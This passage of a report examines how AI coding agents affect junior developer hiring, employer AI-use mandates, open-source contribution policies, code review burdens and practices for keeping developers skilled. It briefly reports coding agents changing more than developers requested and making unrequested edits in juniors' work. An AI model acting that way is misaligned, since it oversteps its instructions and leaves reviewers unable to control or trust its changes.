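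ADP's customers are larger than the average American firm, and the main sample leaves out firms founded after January 2021. In the government's American Community Survey, the gap between the most and least exposed groups from 2022 to 2024 was about 2 percentage points, compared with 13 in the payroll data. But in professional, information and financial services, the two gaps are similar, at 21 and 23 points. Many developers work in these industries, so the payroll data are probably a better guide to software than to the whole economy.

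### Explanations other than AI

Some of the weakness began before ChatGPT. When the pandemic arrived, employers cut hiring less in AI-exposed occupations than in others, and fewer people left those jobs. As a result, by mid-2020 young workers' employment in the most exposed group had gained about 13 points on the least exposed group, compared with 2018–2019. That gain was gone by November 2022. A correction after the pandemic can explain the loss, but a correction alone should have stopped at roughly the 2018–2019 level, and the most exposed group then fell about 17 points further behind.

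Rising interest rates are another possible explanation, since the Federal Reserve began raising them in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT was released. *What is really happening to jobs?*, a brief from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research, cites two papers that found hiring in AI-exposed occupations began to fall between those dates. Yet the occupations most sensitive to interest rates, such as construction, tend to have little exposure to AI. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues adjusted for this sensitivity, their estimate hardly changed, and the gap kept widening long after rates had peaked. But their measure of sensitivity mostly reflects goods industries before 2020, so it may miss how much software companies depended on low interest rates.

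Adjusting for education makes much more difference, halving the gap between the most and least exposed groups from 18 points to 9. Something other than AI may have hurt young graduates, such as disrupted schooling in the pandemic. But AI may be especially good at replacing what people learn at university, in which case the adjustment removes part of AI's own effect.

These checks apply to exposed occupations in general and are weaker evidence about developers in particular. The gap remains when Brynjolfsson and colleagues leave out technology firms or computer occupations, so a slump in the technology industry can't explain the whole pattern. The slump could still explain much of what happened to young developers, because this check excludes them. A 2022 US tax change that stopped companies from immediately deducting software development costs could also explain much of it.

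*Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* (2026), a February note, acknowledges that the fall in young developers' employment has several causes. Once the estimates account for changes affecting each firm as a whole, the decline across jobs exposed to AI becomes significant only in 2024. AI is a more plausible cause from then on, because the models had improved and more companies were using them. But *No Widespread Displacement* (2026), the same researchers' summary of their August update, reports that these firm-adjusted estimates have become more sensitive to choices of method.

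*AI and Coder Employment* (Crane and Soto, 2026), a study by two Federal Reserve economists, found that the number of coders of all ages was still growing, but about 3 percentage points a year more slowly than before ChatGPT. A slowdown in the industries that employ coders didn't account for this, so something specific to coding probably changed. The study did not separate juniors from seniors. Taken together, the evidence makes it likely that AI has reduced the hiring of junior developers since about 2024, but nobody has a reliable estimate of how much.

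### Fewer jobs, or different ones

Even if AI caused the entire fall, that wouldn't show that the juniors who do get hired learn less. A team with two juniors instead of four might give each of them more small bugs to fix and more of a senior's time. The payroll records show who has a job, but not which tasks they do or what they can do a year later.

A company can also keep its junior jobs and remove the training from them. IBM planned to triple its entry-level hiring in 2026, including developers, according to Axios' *IBM plans to triple entry-level hiring this year because of AI* (2026). Its head of human resources, Nickle LaMoreaux, said AI could do most of the entry-level jobs of two or three years earlier, so the company had to rewrite them. Fortune (2026) reports that IBM's software engineers will spend less time on routine coding and more with customers. A junior developer in such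 a job might be the first to hear about the broken links in Brazil, and might learn a good deal about what customers need, but might still never be the one who finds the fault.

LaMoreaux argues for hiring entry-level staff now, warning on IBM's website that without them there will be no pipeline of future senior staff in three to five years. But Hills, in *IBM Plans to Triple Entry-Level Hiring in the US*, notes that the company gave no hiring numbers, and three times a small intake may still be small. IBM also sells AI to other companies, so it has a commercial interest in saying that AI creates junior jobs.

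There are other signs of a recovery. Orosz (2025), who writes a newsletter for software engineers, reported in November that an increasing number of fast-growing and publicly traded technology companies were recruiting juniors. SIEPR says that job postings for developers grew faster over the past year than those for other occupations. However, Tech Times UK's *Is the Entry-Level Tech Job Dying?* (2026) says that senior and AI-related roles led a 15% rise in US software listings. The market for developers can therefore recover without helping beginners much.

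Some of the hiring may have moved to companies that the payroll sample covers poorly. In *AI tooling replaces entry-level coders*, an Associated Press report, Hollingsworth and Forster (2026) describe smaller businesses making up for some of the lost hiring. Startups built around AI seem unlikely to make up for much of it. In *AI-native startups hire fewer juniors, Harvard finds*, Stan (2026) reports that entry-level hiring at these startups was 15% lower than at comparable companies without AI, which fits what Yu and Moon suspected about startups.

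Broad statements about hiring plans are weak evidence on any of this. Human Resources Director's *Early-career hiring remains fundamental despite AI threat* (2026) reports that most firms will keep hiring for entry-level jobs, but it isn't specifically about developers, and a firm could halve its intake and still be hiring. Percentages, on the other hand, can overstate a decline. According to Seldo, juniors fell from 27% to 9% of the engineers Anthropic hires, but the number of juniors hired would be unchanged if the company had tripled its engineering hires.

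### Whether AI helps juniors learn faster

Juniors who get fewer training tasks might still do well if AI helped them learn more from each one or complete more of them. SIEPR reviews experiments in which AI often helped beginners most. With an AI assistant, call-centre staff resolved 15% more problems per hour overall, and novices and less skilled staff resolved 30% more. In a trial of GitHub Copilot, developers finished 56% faster, and the less experienced ones gained most. Juniors who finish more tasks may meet more kinds of problem in their first year. They can also ask an agent basic questions at any hour without worrying about looking stupid.

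But these experiments measured what people produced while they had the AI. People given complete answers learned less in the Trio trial and the school mathematics trial, while Contractor and Reyes found that people with an assistant did better on a later test without it. So faster learning is possible, but a search of the literature up to December 2026 found no study that followed junior developers long enough to show whether those with agents learn to run a system sooner.

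Beginners also have to recognise bad advice. SIEPR describes an experiment in which Kenyan entrepreneurs got an AI adviser. The less skilled ones had lower revenues and profits than those without it, because they tended to follow generic suggestions that didn't suit their business. A junior with the broken links could make a similar mistake by accepting the agent's suggestion to make every link last a day instead of an hour. The complaints from Brazil would stop, but the time-zone bug would remain, and a stolen link anywhere else in the world would work for 24 times as long.

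## Employers' and projects' rules on AI use and responsibility

Employers and open-source projects have written many rules about AI since 2025, and many of these make a particular person responsible for code that an agent wrote. To control the work, that person also needs the authority, understanding, time and means to change, refuse or undo it. A rule can make them answerable without giving them any of these.

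### Two thousand lines in an hour

Suppose a colleague's AI agent has moved a hospital's staff portal, including password resets, to a new login system. The change is 2,000 lines long, and one developer has to approve it before the release in an hour. If she spent the whole hour reading, she would have 1.8 seconds per line.

An hour might still be enough if she helped design the change that morning. She may then know that 150 of the lines handle reset tokens and that most of the others are old code in new files, so she can spend the hour on those 150. If she first hears of the change at three, she has to find the important lines before she can check them. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 55% of developers had difficulty reviewing large or multi-file changes, and 51% had difficulty spotting problems in code that looked plausible.

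She also has to be able to stop the release by refusing it, without her manager holding it against her later. If she approves the change and turns out to be wrong, she needs to be able to undo it, for example by trying the new login on ten members of staff first and keeping the old one ready. But restoring the old code doesn't help if an attacker has already used a stolen reset link to read patients' records.

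A rule that only makes a developer responsible for AI-generated code does not help her understand it. It may make her more careful, and Choudhuri and colleagues found that developers who felt accountable for a task were less willing to let AI produce the work. But once AI has produced the code, if she doesn't know it, the only careful choice is to refuse it.

### When employers count AI use

Whether developers dare to refuse AI tools depends partly on how their employer judges them. *‘I’m not going to force you’* (Munis, 2026) recounts that in April 2025 Luis von Ahn, who runs the language-learning company Duolingo, announced that it would be "AI-first" and would assess employees on their use of AI. Employees at Meta ran a leaderboard of the 250 people who used the most tokens, the units of text that models process and companies pay for. Omnisend, a marketing-software company, offered pay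 rises of 2% to 4% to outstanding AI users, judged by the time and money they saved, their results, and how widely colleagues adopted their methods. Omnisend's measure is harder to game than a token count, but an engineer who does excellent work without AI still can't earn the rise.

Employers can push developers to use AI without formally requiring it. An Amazon engineer quoted in Michigan Public's *Tech CEOs say the era of 'code by AI' is here* (2025) said that managers encouraged staff to use AI in all parts of their work, even where there was no case for it, and that engineers who didn't become more efficient with AI were supposedly doing something wrong. Amazon replied that it does not mandate AI use. Both accounts may be accurate. Amazon has a target for more than 80% of its developers to use AI each week, according to *Amazon admits AI metrics are flawed but says they still count*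 (Tilo, 2026).

None of these employers is known to forbid writing code by hand. The closest case is a San Francisco AI startup that fired two engineers for not using an AI coding tool enough, according to Michigan Public, which cites the technology news site The Information. Milder pressure is probably common, as Adaptavist's survey suggests, and some people quietly ignore it. Munis cites a survey of employees in general, by the software company WalkMe, in which more than a third had skipped AI on tasks where it would interrupt them or slow them down. This is a sensible way to get the task done, but employees who have to hide the decision don't have the authority to make it.

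### Duolingo and Amazon step back

Von Ahn said in April 2026 that Duolingo had stopped assessing people on their AI use. Employees had begun to ask whether the company wanted them to use AI for its own sake, and he decided that what mattered was doing the job as well as possible. If AI can't help with that, he said, "I'm not going to force you". The company had also faced a public backlash in which longtime users said they had deleted the app, so the change may have been partly meant to protect its reputation.

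This gives Duolingo's developers back some authority, because they can now choose to work by hand without being marked down for it. The only evidence is a company statement and von Ahn's comments on a podcast, and Munis gives no figures on whether anyone now works differently.

An unofficial leaderboard at Amazon, called Kirorank, scored staff on their activity on Kiro, the company's AI platform for developers. Some employees had agents do pointless tasks to climb it, a practice known as "tokenmaxxing". Amazon closed the leaderboard in May 2026, according to *Amazon warns against tokenmaxxing* (Osmonbekov, 2026).

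*An update from Amazon engineering leadership on the role of the developer* (Terkowitz, 2026) introduces a memo to Amazon's engineers, which the company published on 27 October. In the memo, senior engineers call token counts and similar measures "deeply flawed" because these are disconnected from what matters. They say an engineer whose work doesn't benefit from current AI tools should treat this as "a finding, not a failing", write down the reasons, share them with colleagues and a manager, and look for solutions. *Amazon rewrites its software engineering playbook* (Bishop, 2026) reports that the company's revised description of the engineer's role emphasises results for customers over how much AI people use.

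Under the memo, an engineer at Amazon may say that AI doesn't help, but she has to make the case, while a colleague who delegates everything to AI has to justify that only if he is among the heaviest users. The memo also urges engineers who haven't yet adopted AI to start using it in their daily work as soon as possible. It advises managers to look at the tenth percentile of AI use to find out why those people or teams use it so little, and at the ninetieth to check that heavy use produces more. Tilo points out that the memo leaves open whether usage figures count in formal performance reviews or promotions, which an engineer would most want to know before refusing to use AI.

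According to the memo, Amazon keeps the measures because they correlate well with the outputs that matter. It says the teams that embraced AI most deliver more, and that those "not adopting AI or increasing output metrics are falling behind". This argument is partly circular, because output metrics such as the number of code changes are among the measures the memo calls flawed. Strong teams may also adopt new tools sooner, and would then have had better results anyway.

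These retreats have little to do with developers' skills. The memo's objections to chasing usage figures are higher costs and more complex software. Osmonbekov mentions an unnamed company that accidentally spent 500 million dollars on Claude in a month. Tobi Lütke, who runs the online-shop company Shopify, had called embracing AI "a baseline expectation", but by September 2026 he was complaining of "slop grenades", AI-generated emails and code that colleagues have to review. Lütke was worried about wasted time, and von Ahn about poor results.

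A rule made to save money protects skill only incidentally, and that protection could disappear when tokens get cheaper. Amazon's exemption doesn't cover an engineer who wants to debug by hand to stay in practice, because AI would probably help her fix the bug sooner. Judging people by results can also push them to delegate to AI. Bishop describes a team in Amazon's cloud division that took an open-source AI model from idea to public release in only a few days. If managers come to expect that pace from everyone, developers will hand their coding to AI even without a usage target. The articles on the memo appeared within a week of it, too early to show any effect on how engineers work.

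### Projects that require a human author

Open-source projects have the opposite problem, because they receive more AI-written code than they want. *We Permit the Use of AI, but [...]* (Hora, Robbes and Zacchiroli, 2026) examined the 2,000 most popular repositories on GitHub and 36 other well-known projects and organisations, and found 281 policies on AI contributions. Most of these policies are very new. The researchers separately tracked 92 files devoted entirely to AI policy. Projects created 84 of these files in 2026 and have already revised about half of the 92.

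| What the policy does | Share of 281 policies |
|---|---|
| Permits or encourages AI in code contributions | 83.3% |
| Forbids AI in code contributions | 14.9% |
| Requires a high level of human involvement | 67.3% |
| Requires contributors to disclose AI use | 48.8% |
| Makes the human contributor accountable | 43.4% |

The 67.3% covers rules of very different strictness, because the researchers counted any requirement for human review, understanding, testing or something similar as high involvement. Ghostty, a terminal program, has one of the strictest rules, which says contributors must fully understand all their code and be able to explain it without AI tools (quoted in an earlier study of 118 policies, *AI Policy, Disclosure, and Human in the Loop*, Hora and Robbes, 2026). At the other extreme, the browser extension gemini-voyager tells contributors they needn't fully understand every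 line the agent wrote.

Contributors to LLVM, a widely used collection of compiler tools, may use any tool in their work, but they must read and review everything a model produces before they ask anyone else to look at it. Under LLVM's published policy, the contributor "is always the author and is fully accountable". Contributors should also be able to answer questions about their work during review, and newcomers should start with small contributions that they can fully understand.

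The rule that contributors must understand their code formally gives them nothing. It can still work in open source, because a volunteer who doesn't yet understand 2,000 lines can usually spend another week on them and can always decide not to submit. The developer at the hospital, whose release is due at four o'clock, can't do either. If her employer adopted Ghostty's rule without postponing the release, she would have to break the rule or refuse, though having a rule to cite might at least make refusing easier.

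Maintainers, who run a project and decide what goes into it, get much more from these policies than contributors do. Hora and colleagues counted 188 measures against low-quality AI contributions, of which 91 let maintainers close a proposed change with little or no review and 39 let them ban or block the person who sent it. These measures give reviewers authority and save them time, which is why LLVM adopted its policy. LLVM's *[docs] Add human-in-the-loop policy for tool-assisted contributions* cites a rise in nuisance contributions during 2025 and requires each contribution to be worth the time it takes to review.

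Requiring approval before code is submitted would help most with the hospital's change, but this measure is rarer. The maintainers of Docusaurus, a tool for building documentation sites, require discussion and approval before anyone submits a significant change, because they get thousand-line AI-generated changes that add features nobody requested. Only six of the 188 measures are of this kind, and three limit how many changes a contributor may have open at once. Prior approval lets reviewers settle the design while it is still easy to change, so they know what the code is meant to do before they read it.

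Enforcement is difficult because a contributor who doesn't understand their contribution can ask an AI to answer the reviewer's questions. A rule in 78 of the policies forbids AI-written comments, discussion or feedback. Maintainers mostly say they want conversations to stay human, but if contributors obey the rule, reviewers can also use questions to test their understanding. Other rules are too vague to enforce. Hora and Robbes found policies that require disclosure when AI's part in the work is "significant" or "substantial", without defining those terms.

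Responsibility for code can be shared. The maintainers of uv, a package manager for Python, hold contributors responsible for the code they publish but accept responsibility themselves for what they merge and release. A company could similarly hold both the developer who approved a release and the manager who set its deadline responsible for it, which would give the manager a reason to move the deadline.

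One of LLVM's rules is plainly about skill. It forbids using AI to fix problems labelled "good first issue", which are seldom urgent and exist partly so that newcomers can learn the codebase. The project gives up some quick fixes as a result. Neither of the two studies measured how the policies affect contributions or contributors' understanding, so for now readers can judge the policies only by their text.

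### Review, risk limits and records inside companies

Companies publish fewer of their rules. Khojah, Mohamad, Erlenhov and two colleagues interviewed one manager at each of 11 organisations, eight of them in Sweden, for *LLM Company Policies and Policy Implications in Software Organizations* (IEEE Software, 2026). The interviews were about chatbots, so they provide little evidence about rules for approving actions taken by AI tools.

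These managers worried most about employees pasting customer data or company secrets into a chatbot. Only three companies had a formal policy document, and a fourth put its rules in the chatbot's terms of use. Most of the others passed on their rules in conversation, by email or in announcements. Often the rule was a single line about not sharing confidential information, and such a rule does not give developers more control over their code.

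Most of the companies required someone to review and verify chatbot output, generally through the process they already used for work by their own engineers or outside suppliers. A team lead at an aviation company said that third-party code had to go through "quite rigorous testing" before use. If the hospital applied that standard to its agents' code, it probably could not release the 2,000 lines at four. But Khojah and colleagues report no rule on how long a review should take or how large a change may be, and a reviewer can easily meet a review requirement without checking the code carefully.

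Some companies limited AI use according to risk. The two aviation companies and the carmaker didn't use chatbots for software development, so their developers presumably still knew the code from writing it themselves. Other companies didn't let junior engineers use chatbots until they had shown they could do so responsibly. One chief executive had noticed juniors taking the answers "too much for granted". That rule takes authority away from juniors, though it may also give them practice. The managers cited product quality and their trust in the team as reasons, and none measured whether the juniors learned more.

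None of the 11 policies covered accountability, such as what happens to an employee who breaks the rules. The managers said this was because no such case had come up yet. A developer at one of these companies therefore can't know in advance what would happen to her if she approved a bad change.

Boris Cherny, Anthropic's head of Claude Code, stated a stricter standard than most when he told NPR in October 2025 that "every line of code should be reviewed by an engineer". Ten months later, Anthropic's agents were producing more code than its employees could review line by line. A company that requires people to review every line also has to limit how much code its agents produce, or people will approve code they haven't read.

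Wu and colleagues asked developers what safeguards they used. Half required extra human review for high-risk changes, 53% restricted what agents could access, and 63% required approval or a warning before risky actions. Only 21% relied on another developer to review agents' code, but about a third of the respondents worked freelance or independently, so many may have had no one to ask. Labelling work as risky doesn't guarantee that people check it more carefully, since developers of safety-critical systems approved most types of agent action without close review more often than other developers did.

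Just 20% logged or audited what their agents did. Logs can serve either the employer or the developer. The safety-critical companies in Khojah and colleagues' study wanted access to employees' chatbot prompts in case they needed them, but did not actively check them. Such records help a company find out afterwards who did what. A developer deciding whether to approve a change needs different information, such as a short list of the commands the agent ran and the files it opened.

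### What developers ask for

Wu and colleagues also asked developers what would make them willing to give agents more autonomy. In more than half of the responses, developers wanted to be able to limit what an agent can touch, see what it has done or undo its actions. When asked where an agent should stop and check in, 65% chose changes to critical, production or security-sensitive code, and 57% chose ambiguous instructions. Among those who had intervened because an agent changed more than they requested, 59% wanted it to check in when it departed from the plan, compared with 34% of the others.

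Developers are mostly asking for changes to the tools, whereas the open-source policies mostly put duties on people. Being able to undo a change after release helps a hurried reviewer more than a reminder that she is accountable. Yet it isn't among the six subjects by which Hora and colleagues classified policies, and the managers whom Khojah and colleagues interviewed didn't raise it.

| Rule | What it gives the developer at three o'clock | What could still go wrong |
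|---|---|---|
| The approver is accountable | A reason to be careful | She is careful and still can't understand the code by four |
| The approver must be able to explain the code | Grounds for refusing | Her manager overrules her |
| The team approves large changes before anyone starts | Knowledge of the design, and an earlier chance to split it up | The code doesn't follow the design |
| A second developer reviews high-risk code | Another reader, and support if she refuses | He has the same hour and assumes she checked |
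| The agent's actions are logged | A way to see which commands it ran | She has no time to read the log |
| The old login stays ready for use | A way to undo the release | An attacker gets in before anyone notices |

None of these rules gives her more time, and nothing on the developers' list does so directly. An agent that had to stop after 300 lines would give her some, because she could check each part before the agent wrote the next. A company could also require an extra day of review for any change above a certain size, but it would lose some of the speed it bought the agents for. That may be why rules about responsibility are more popular.

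### Works councils and unions

A developer who asks alone for an extra day can look slow, but employees who negotiate together can ask for it on everyone's behalf. Such agreements are likely to be found in Germany, where employees can elect a works council with legal rights. Under the Works Constitution Act, an employer must inform and consult the council about plans to use AI in work processes, but can proceed despite its objections. The employer does need the council's agreement to introduce technology that can monitor employees' behaviour or performance, which would very probably include a dashboard of each engineer's token use.

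*Der mitbestimmte Algorithmus*, from the Hans-Böckler-Stiftung, a foundation linked to Germany's trade unions, proposes applying these rights to AI through negotiation plans, checklists and a moderated discussion of what a system should do. It distinguishes technology that assists people from technology to which they delegate tasks. A works council could use that distinction to accept code completion quickly and bargain harder over agents. But the project behind the paper planned its trials in administration and manufacturing, not software development.

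The union IG Metall, as an employer, has binding agreements that allow some uses of AI and rule out others, based on trials that its 2,500 staff carried out together, according to Neue Narrative's *Wie die IG Metall KI-Nutzung eingeführt hat, ohne die Belegschaft zu verunsichern*. The agreements cover AI in general. A union may also be more willing than most employers to make such agreements, so this example doesn't show what a software company would accept.

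*Gute Arbeit mit KI* (2026), a position paper by the research institute Fraunhofer IAO and the services union ver.di, presents ten principles for combining AI's potential with employees' interests. It binds no employer. None of these documents is an agreement on coding agents. Some companies may well have one, since works agreements are often internal, but without a published example nobody can check whether such agreements give developers time to review or protect those who refuse.

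Company-level agreements also have limits. Klengel, who directs the Hans Böckler Foundation's labour-law institute, argues in *Heute diskutieren über die Lösungen von morgen* (2026) that works councils are doing their best to reduce the risks of AI but will need standards that apply beyond a single company. One reason to agree is that a firm that gives its reviewers an extra day may lose work to a competitor that doesn't. Such standards seem unlikely to come soon. In early December 2026, Germany's union and employers' confederations agreed a common position on AI's opportunities for the economy but not on the role of works councils and other forms of co-determination (*DGB und BDA einigen sich bei KI-Papier nicht auf Mitbestimmung*, 2026).

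## Practices meant to keep developers skilled

An extra day for review helps only developers who can still read and question the code. Developers, researchers and toolmakers have proposed many ways to keep that ability while agents write most of the code, but few of them have tested their ideas. The best evidence comes from studies of beginners.

### Days and tasks without AI

*No AI Fridays*, by lazilyevaluated, is a campaign for software teams to turn off their AI assistants one day a week, write code by hand and read the documentation. Teams can leave AI reviewers on, because developers may learn from comments on code they wrote themselves. Bainbridge suggested similar periods of manual work for plant operators in 1983.

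The campaign's website lists one adopter, htmx, a library for building web pages. The only evidence is a statement by htmx's author that "as the CEO of HTMX, I've mandated No AI Fridays". This may be a joke, because htmx's page explaining its in-jokes includes one that its creator declared everyone CEO. A search up to December 2026 found no organisation that verifiably keeps a regular AI-free day for its developers, and no measurement of how such a day affects their skills.

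A few other examples come close to being practices that keep developers skilled. Atlassian, which makes software for teams, publishes a template for a two-day exercise in which people use AI as much as they can on one day and not at all on the other, then write down what they noticed. This could show a team where it depends on AI, but one day without AI is too short to count as practice. In *Do you know of any company that went back to hand-written code?*, an online discussion from August 2026, someone at a startup was considering rewriting the core of its product without AI, but to make the code simpler rather than to improve developers' skills. Osmonbekov reported Amazon's advice that more AI use doesn't necessarily mean better work, but that advice doesn't set aside any time for practice. LLVM's ban on using AI for beginners' issues is the clearest published rule that protects practice,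 but it covers only those issues.

Some developers stop using AI for a while. In *One month without AI*, Bustikiller (2026) concludes that using agents at work was making the author lazy and a worse developer. Nobody tested the developer's skills before or after the month without AI.

The more AI raises a developer's output, the larger the share she loses by working without it one day a week, although the campaign argues that large productivity gains make the day easy to spare. If AI raises her output by 24%, as in the Microsoft comparison, working without it every Friday reduces her weekly output by about 4%. The reduction is 10% if AI doubles her output and 18% if AI multiplies it by ten.

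Developers might also save their difficult work for Monday, much as METR's participants held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. They would then spend AI-free Fridays practising what they already do easily. Developers can avoid this by choosing particular tasks to do by hand. A developer could diagnose one difficult bug a week without AI, or write the function that checks reset tokens and leave the email template to the agent. The pilot studies suggest that diagnosis is more worth practising than syntax, but no one has measured how this practice affects developers.

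### Explaining, predicting and retyping

Other practices keep the agent but make the developer think about its code. The strongest evidence for any of them comes from an experiment in *Mitigating "Epistemic Debt" in Generative AI-Scaffolded Novice Programming using Metacognitive Scripts* (Sankaranarayanan, 2026). Its 78 participants were students or recent graduates of coding courses who knew basic JavaScript but had no professional experience with React. One group worked without AI, another used it freely, and a third had to explain the AI's code before keeping it.

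In the third group, whenever the AI inserted two or more lines, a window blocked the editor and participants had to explain how the code worked. A second AI model scored the explanation from 1 to 5. Anyone who scored below 3 got a few guiding questions and had to try again. An explanation that a function sends a course's ID to the database and then changes the page scored only 2, because it doesn't explain why the code works.

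Both AI groups produced programs that worked better than those of the group without AI, and the two AI groups did not differ significantly. But in a later 30-minute maintenance task without AI, 77% of those who had used it freely failed, compared with 39% of those who had been made to explain. If these two groups were the same size, 20 of 26 people failed in the first and 10 of 26 in the second, and the true gap could plausibly be between about 14 and 63 percentage points.

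The requirement to explain was assigned at random, so this is better evidence than the patterns of use in the Trio trial. But it concerns beginners' ability to maintain code soon after making it, not their skill months later. Some of the benefit may also have come from the extra time that explaining made participants spend with the code. A professional in a hurry could ask another AI for an explanation and paste it in.

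A developer can also work out some of the steps before she sees any code. *Exploring the Design Space of Cognitive Engagement Techniques with AI-Generated Code* (2024) compares seven ways of getting beginners to engage with AI-generated code. In the most effective one, the learner said what had to happen at each step before the AI revealed the code for it. A developer could similarly list the steps of a password reset, including scrambling the token before storing it, and may then notice if the agent's code stores the token unscrambled.

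Another practice is predicting what code will do before running it. A developer might predict that a password reset link will fail on the second click, then try it. If the link still works, she has found either a bug or a gap in her understanding. This takes less than a minute, but the evidence that it would help professionals is indirect.

Asking the AI for an explanation is easier still, but the results are mixed. People who asked for explanations scored well in the Trio trial and poorly in Balepur and colleagues' experiment. How the tool presents the explanation may matter. *A Systematic Literature Review of the Use of GenAI Assistants* (2025) describes an experiment with Ivie, a tool that attaches short explanations to newly generated code. Programmers answered 90.2% of comprehension questions correctly with Ivie and 65.0% with a chatbot in their editor. This is a large gain in understanding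 new code, but it doesn't show that the programmers gained lasting skill.

Retyping AI-generated code is the most laborious of these practices. In *Prevent cognitive debt by manually retyping LLM-generated code*, Sethi (2026) says he tells his AI assistant never to change a file in his personal projects unless he asks. Instead, it shows him each edit in the chat for him to type in, and any command that would change the project for him to run. He says this makes him stop at anything he doesn't understand, and he now knows where everything is in his code. He guesses he works twice as fast as he would without AI, rather than ten times.

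In the Trio trial, people who retyped the assistant's code did no better on the quiz than people who pasted it. Sethi's understanding may come from looking things up and reorganising the code as he types, rather than from the typing itself, and he could do both while reading. At 40 characters a line and 200 characters a minute, 400 lines take 80 minutes to type, and the hospital's 2,000-line change would take nearly seven hours.

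### Tools that try to teach

In their learning modes, commercial tools give hints or ask questions instead of giving the answer. Fan found no evaluation published up to mid-2026 of whether any such mode improves learning in actual use. The closest evidence is the school mathematics trial, in which hints did no detectable harm.

A learning mode that answers every question with another question may leave a beginner stuck. Fan describes a semester-long trial by Alsaiari and colleagues in which 329 students got different kinds of AI feedback. Students who were told what to fix had about three times the odds of revising their work compared with those who were only prompted to reflect, and a mixture of the two worked best. Developers can also switch a learning mode off, and are most likely to do so when a deadline is close.

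Some tutoring tools teach people to use AI rather than to program. In *Prompt Coach* (2026), 15 professional developers at one organisation wrote better prompts after an hour with a tutor built into their editor. The study didn't test whether they could write or debug code better.

*Agents That Teach*, a July 2026 proposal from the consultancy Accenture, describes a prototype called SHIELD that runs alongside a coding agent and records which programming concepts the developer seems to know. Suppose a payment service sends a shop's server a message each time a customer pays, and some messages don't get through. The agent changes the code to wait longer after each failed attempt and adds a small random delay so that the failed messages aren't all resent at once. If SHIELD has no evidence that the developer knows this technique, it queues a question about it. She answers when she likes, gets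 a short lesson if her answer is incomplete, and then takes another quick test.

The only evidence Accenture has reported for SHIELD is promising feedback from within the company, and its user studies are still to come. SHIELD's questions wait in a queue, so they don't interrupt anyone, but a busy developer can ignore them for weeks. SHIELD can also start its record of what a developer knows from code she wrote by hand, on the assumption that she knows everything in it. If she last wrote code by hand two years ago, the record could include skills she has since lost.

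### A map of the project

Chou, Choudhuri and colleagues (2026), in *Vibe-GUIDE*, tried to help developers understand a project without giving them lessons. Their interface puts a map of the program beside the chat with the agent. The map divides the program into at most about eight parts, named for what they do, with arrows showing how they work together. A part blinks while the agent works on it and stays highlighted after the agent has changed it.

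The researchers randomly gave eight developers the map and eight the same interface without it. All 16 had 15 minutes for each of three tasks extending a program that converts plain text into web pages. They then took a comprehension test with the interface open but couldn't ask the agent anything. The table gives the median for each group. Cliff's delta is the share of all possible pairs of a map user and a chat user in which the map user had the higher figure, minus the share in which the chat user did.

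| Measure | Map | Chat only | Cliff's delta (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features they had built (main score, out of 16) | 6.0 | 5.5 | 0.03 (−0.49 to 0.53) |
| A feature they had not changed (out of 5) | 2.5 | 0.5 | 0.39 (−0.23 to 0.78) |
| How parts of the program relate (out of 18) | 7.5 | 4.0 | 0.45 (−0.15 to 0.81) |
| Where exactly the code is (out of 5) | 0.5 | 2.0 | −0.45 (−0.80 to 0.12) |
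| Extra minutes on later tasks, compared with the first | 0.4 | 4.5 | −0.80 (−0.95 to −0.37) |

The main result is inconclusive because the interval includes both a large benefit and a large harm. Map users seemed to know more about how the parts fit together and less about where to find the code, but chance could explain both differences. They could also look at the map during the test, so they may have read the relationships off the screen.

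The clearest difference is that map users kept up their pace on the later tasks while the others slowed down. Chou and colleagues had not planned this comparison and looked at many measures, so they treat it as a finding that needs retesting. Map users also trusted the agent slightly less (a median of 17 out of 20, compared with 18 for the others) and found the work slightly more mentally demanding, though they reported less effort.

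Every attempt passed its automated tests, but the typical participant got little more than a third of the marks for understanding what they had built. Although a map can make an agent's work easier to check, all eight participants who used one admitted accepting some changes without really checking them.

### Mentoring and reviewing prompts

A senior colleague's questions are hard to ignore. Feng and colleagues interviewed one senior developer who mentors juniors by asking why they chose an approach and what they expect to see next. Another complained that juniors now tell him something doesn't work without suggesting why. A team could ask developers to include a possible explanation with every request for help, which would take almost no effort.

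Feng and colleagues propose building this kind of questioning into code review. In a prompt and code review, the junior developer submits the code with a description of the problem and the expected result, the two or three prompts that mattered most, and a short explanation, in their own words, of why they chose this solution.

Suppose the junior developer with the Brazilian password-reset bug had used an agent. He writes that reset links sent to customers in Brazil have already expired when they arrive, and that they should last an hour. His key prompts are "Why do customers in Brazil say their links have expired?" and "Make reset links last four hours." He explains that Brazil is three hours behind universal time, so a four-hour limit gives customers there one hour to use the link. But the change would also make links last four hours everywhere else.

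If the senior developer saw only the code, she would see a 1 become a 4 and might just tell him to fix the time zone. From his prompts, she can see that he went from a complaint to a fix without asking what caused the problem. She asks why he thought the links were too short, much as one senior in the study wanted to ask a junior where the idea for a prompt had come from. He says the customers used the word "expired".

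She then asks what time the database should show for a link sent from São Paulo at noon. He works out that it should be 15:00 in universal time, looks, and finds 12:00, so he knows the server is storing local time. He corrects that, restores the one-hour limit, and checks the other code that stores times. Before approving the change, she has him read all of it for edits he didn't ask for. A senior in the study found such edits in another junior's work.

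The seniors in the study spent about 12 minutes on each review. One review a day would therefore take a senior an hour a week, and the junior would also need time to prepare. Most teams can spare that time, though one junior said that seniors were already too busy to review code thoroughly.

It is not known whether these reviews improve anyone's skills, and Feng and colleagues call for research on that and on the burden for reviewers. One senior developer objected to the reviews, comparing them to questioning people about their use of Stack Overflow. Two seniors preferred to sit and work with the junior developer when they could. Juniors who choose which prompts to show can leave out the embarrassing ones, which may be the most useful to discuss. The conversation probably matters more than the prompts, because the junior has to predict something and then check it.

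### What each practice costs

| Practice | Cost in time | Likely benefit | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-free Fridays | 4% to 18% of output in the examples above | Practice in writing and debugging | No measurements |
| One difficult bug a week by hand | A few hours | Practice in diagnosis | No measurements, but fits theory |
| Explaining code before keeping it | Probably minutes per change | Knowing the code | One randomised experiment, with beginners |
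| Naming each step before seeing code | Probably minutes per feature | Practice in design | One comparison, with beginners |
| Retyping | 80 minutes for 400 lines | Closer reading | One favourable account; no gain in the Trio trial |
| Learning modes | Slower answers | Learning something new | No evaluation of a mode in use |
| SHIELD | Minutes per question | Filling gaps in knowledge | No user study |
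| Vibe-GUIDE | Little, once a team has it | Seeing how parts fit together | 16 people, inconclusive |
| Prompt and code review | 12 minutes of a senior's time, plus preparation | Better reasoning by juniors | Nobody has tested the effect |

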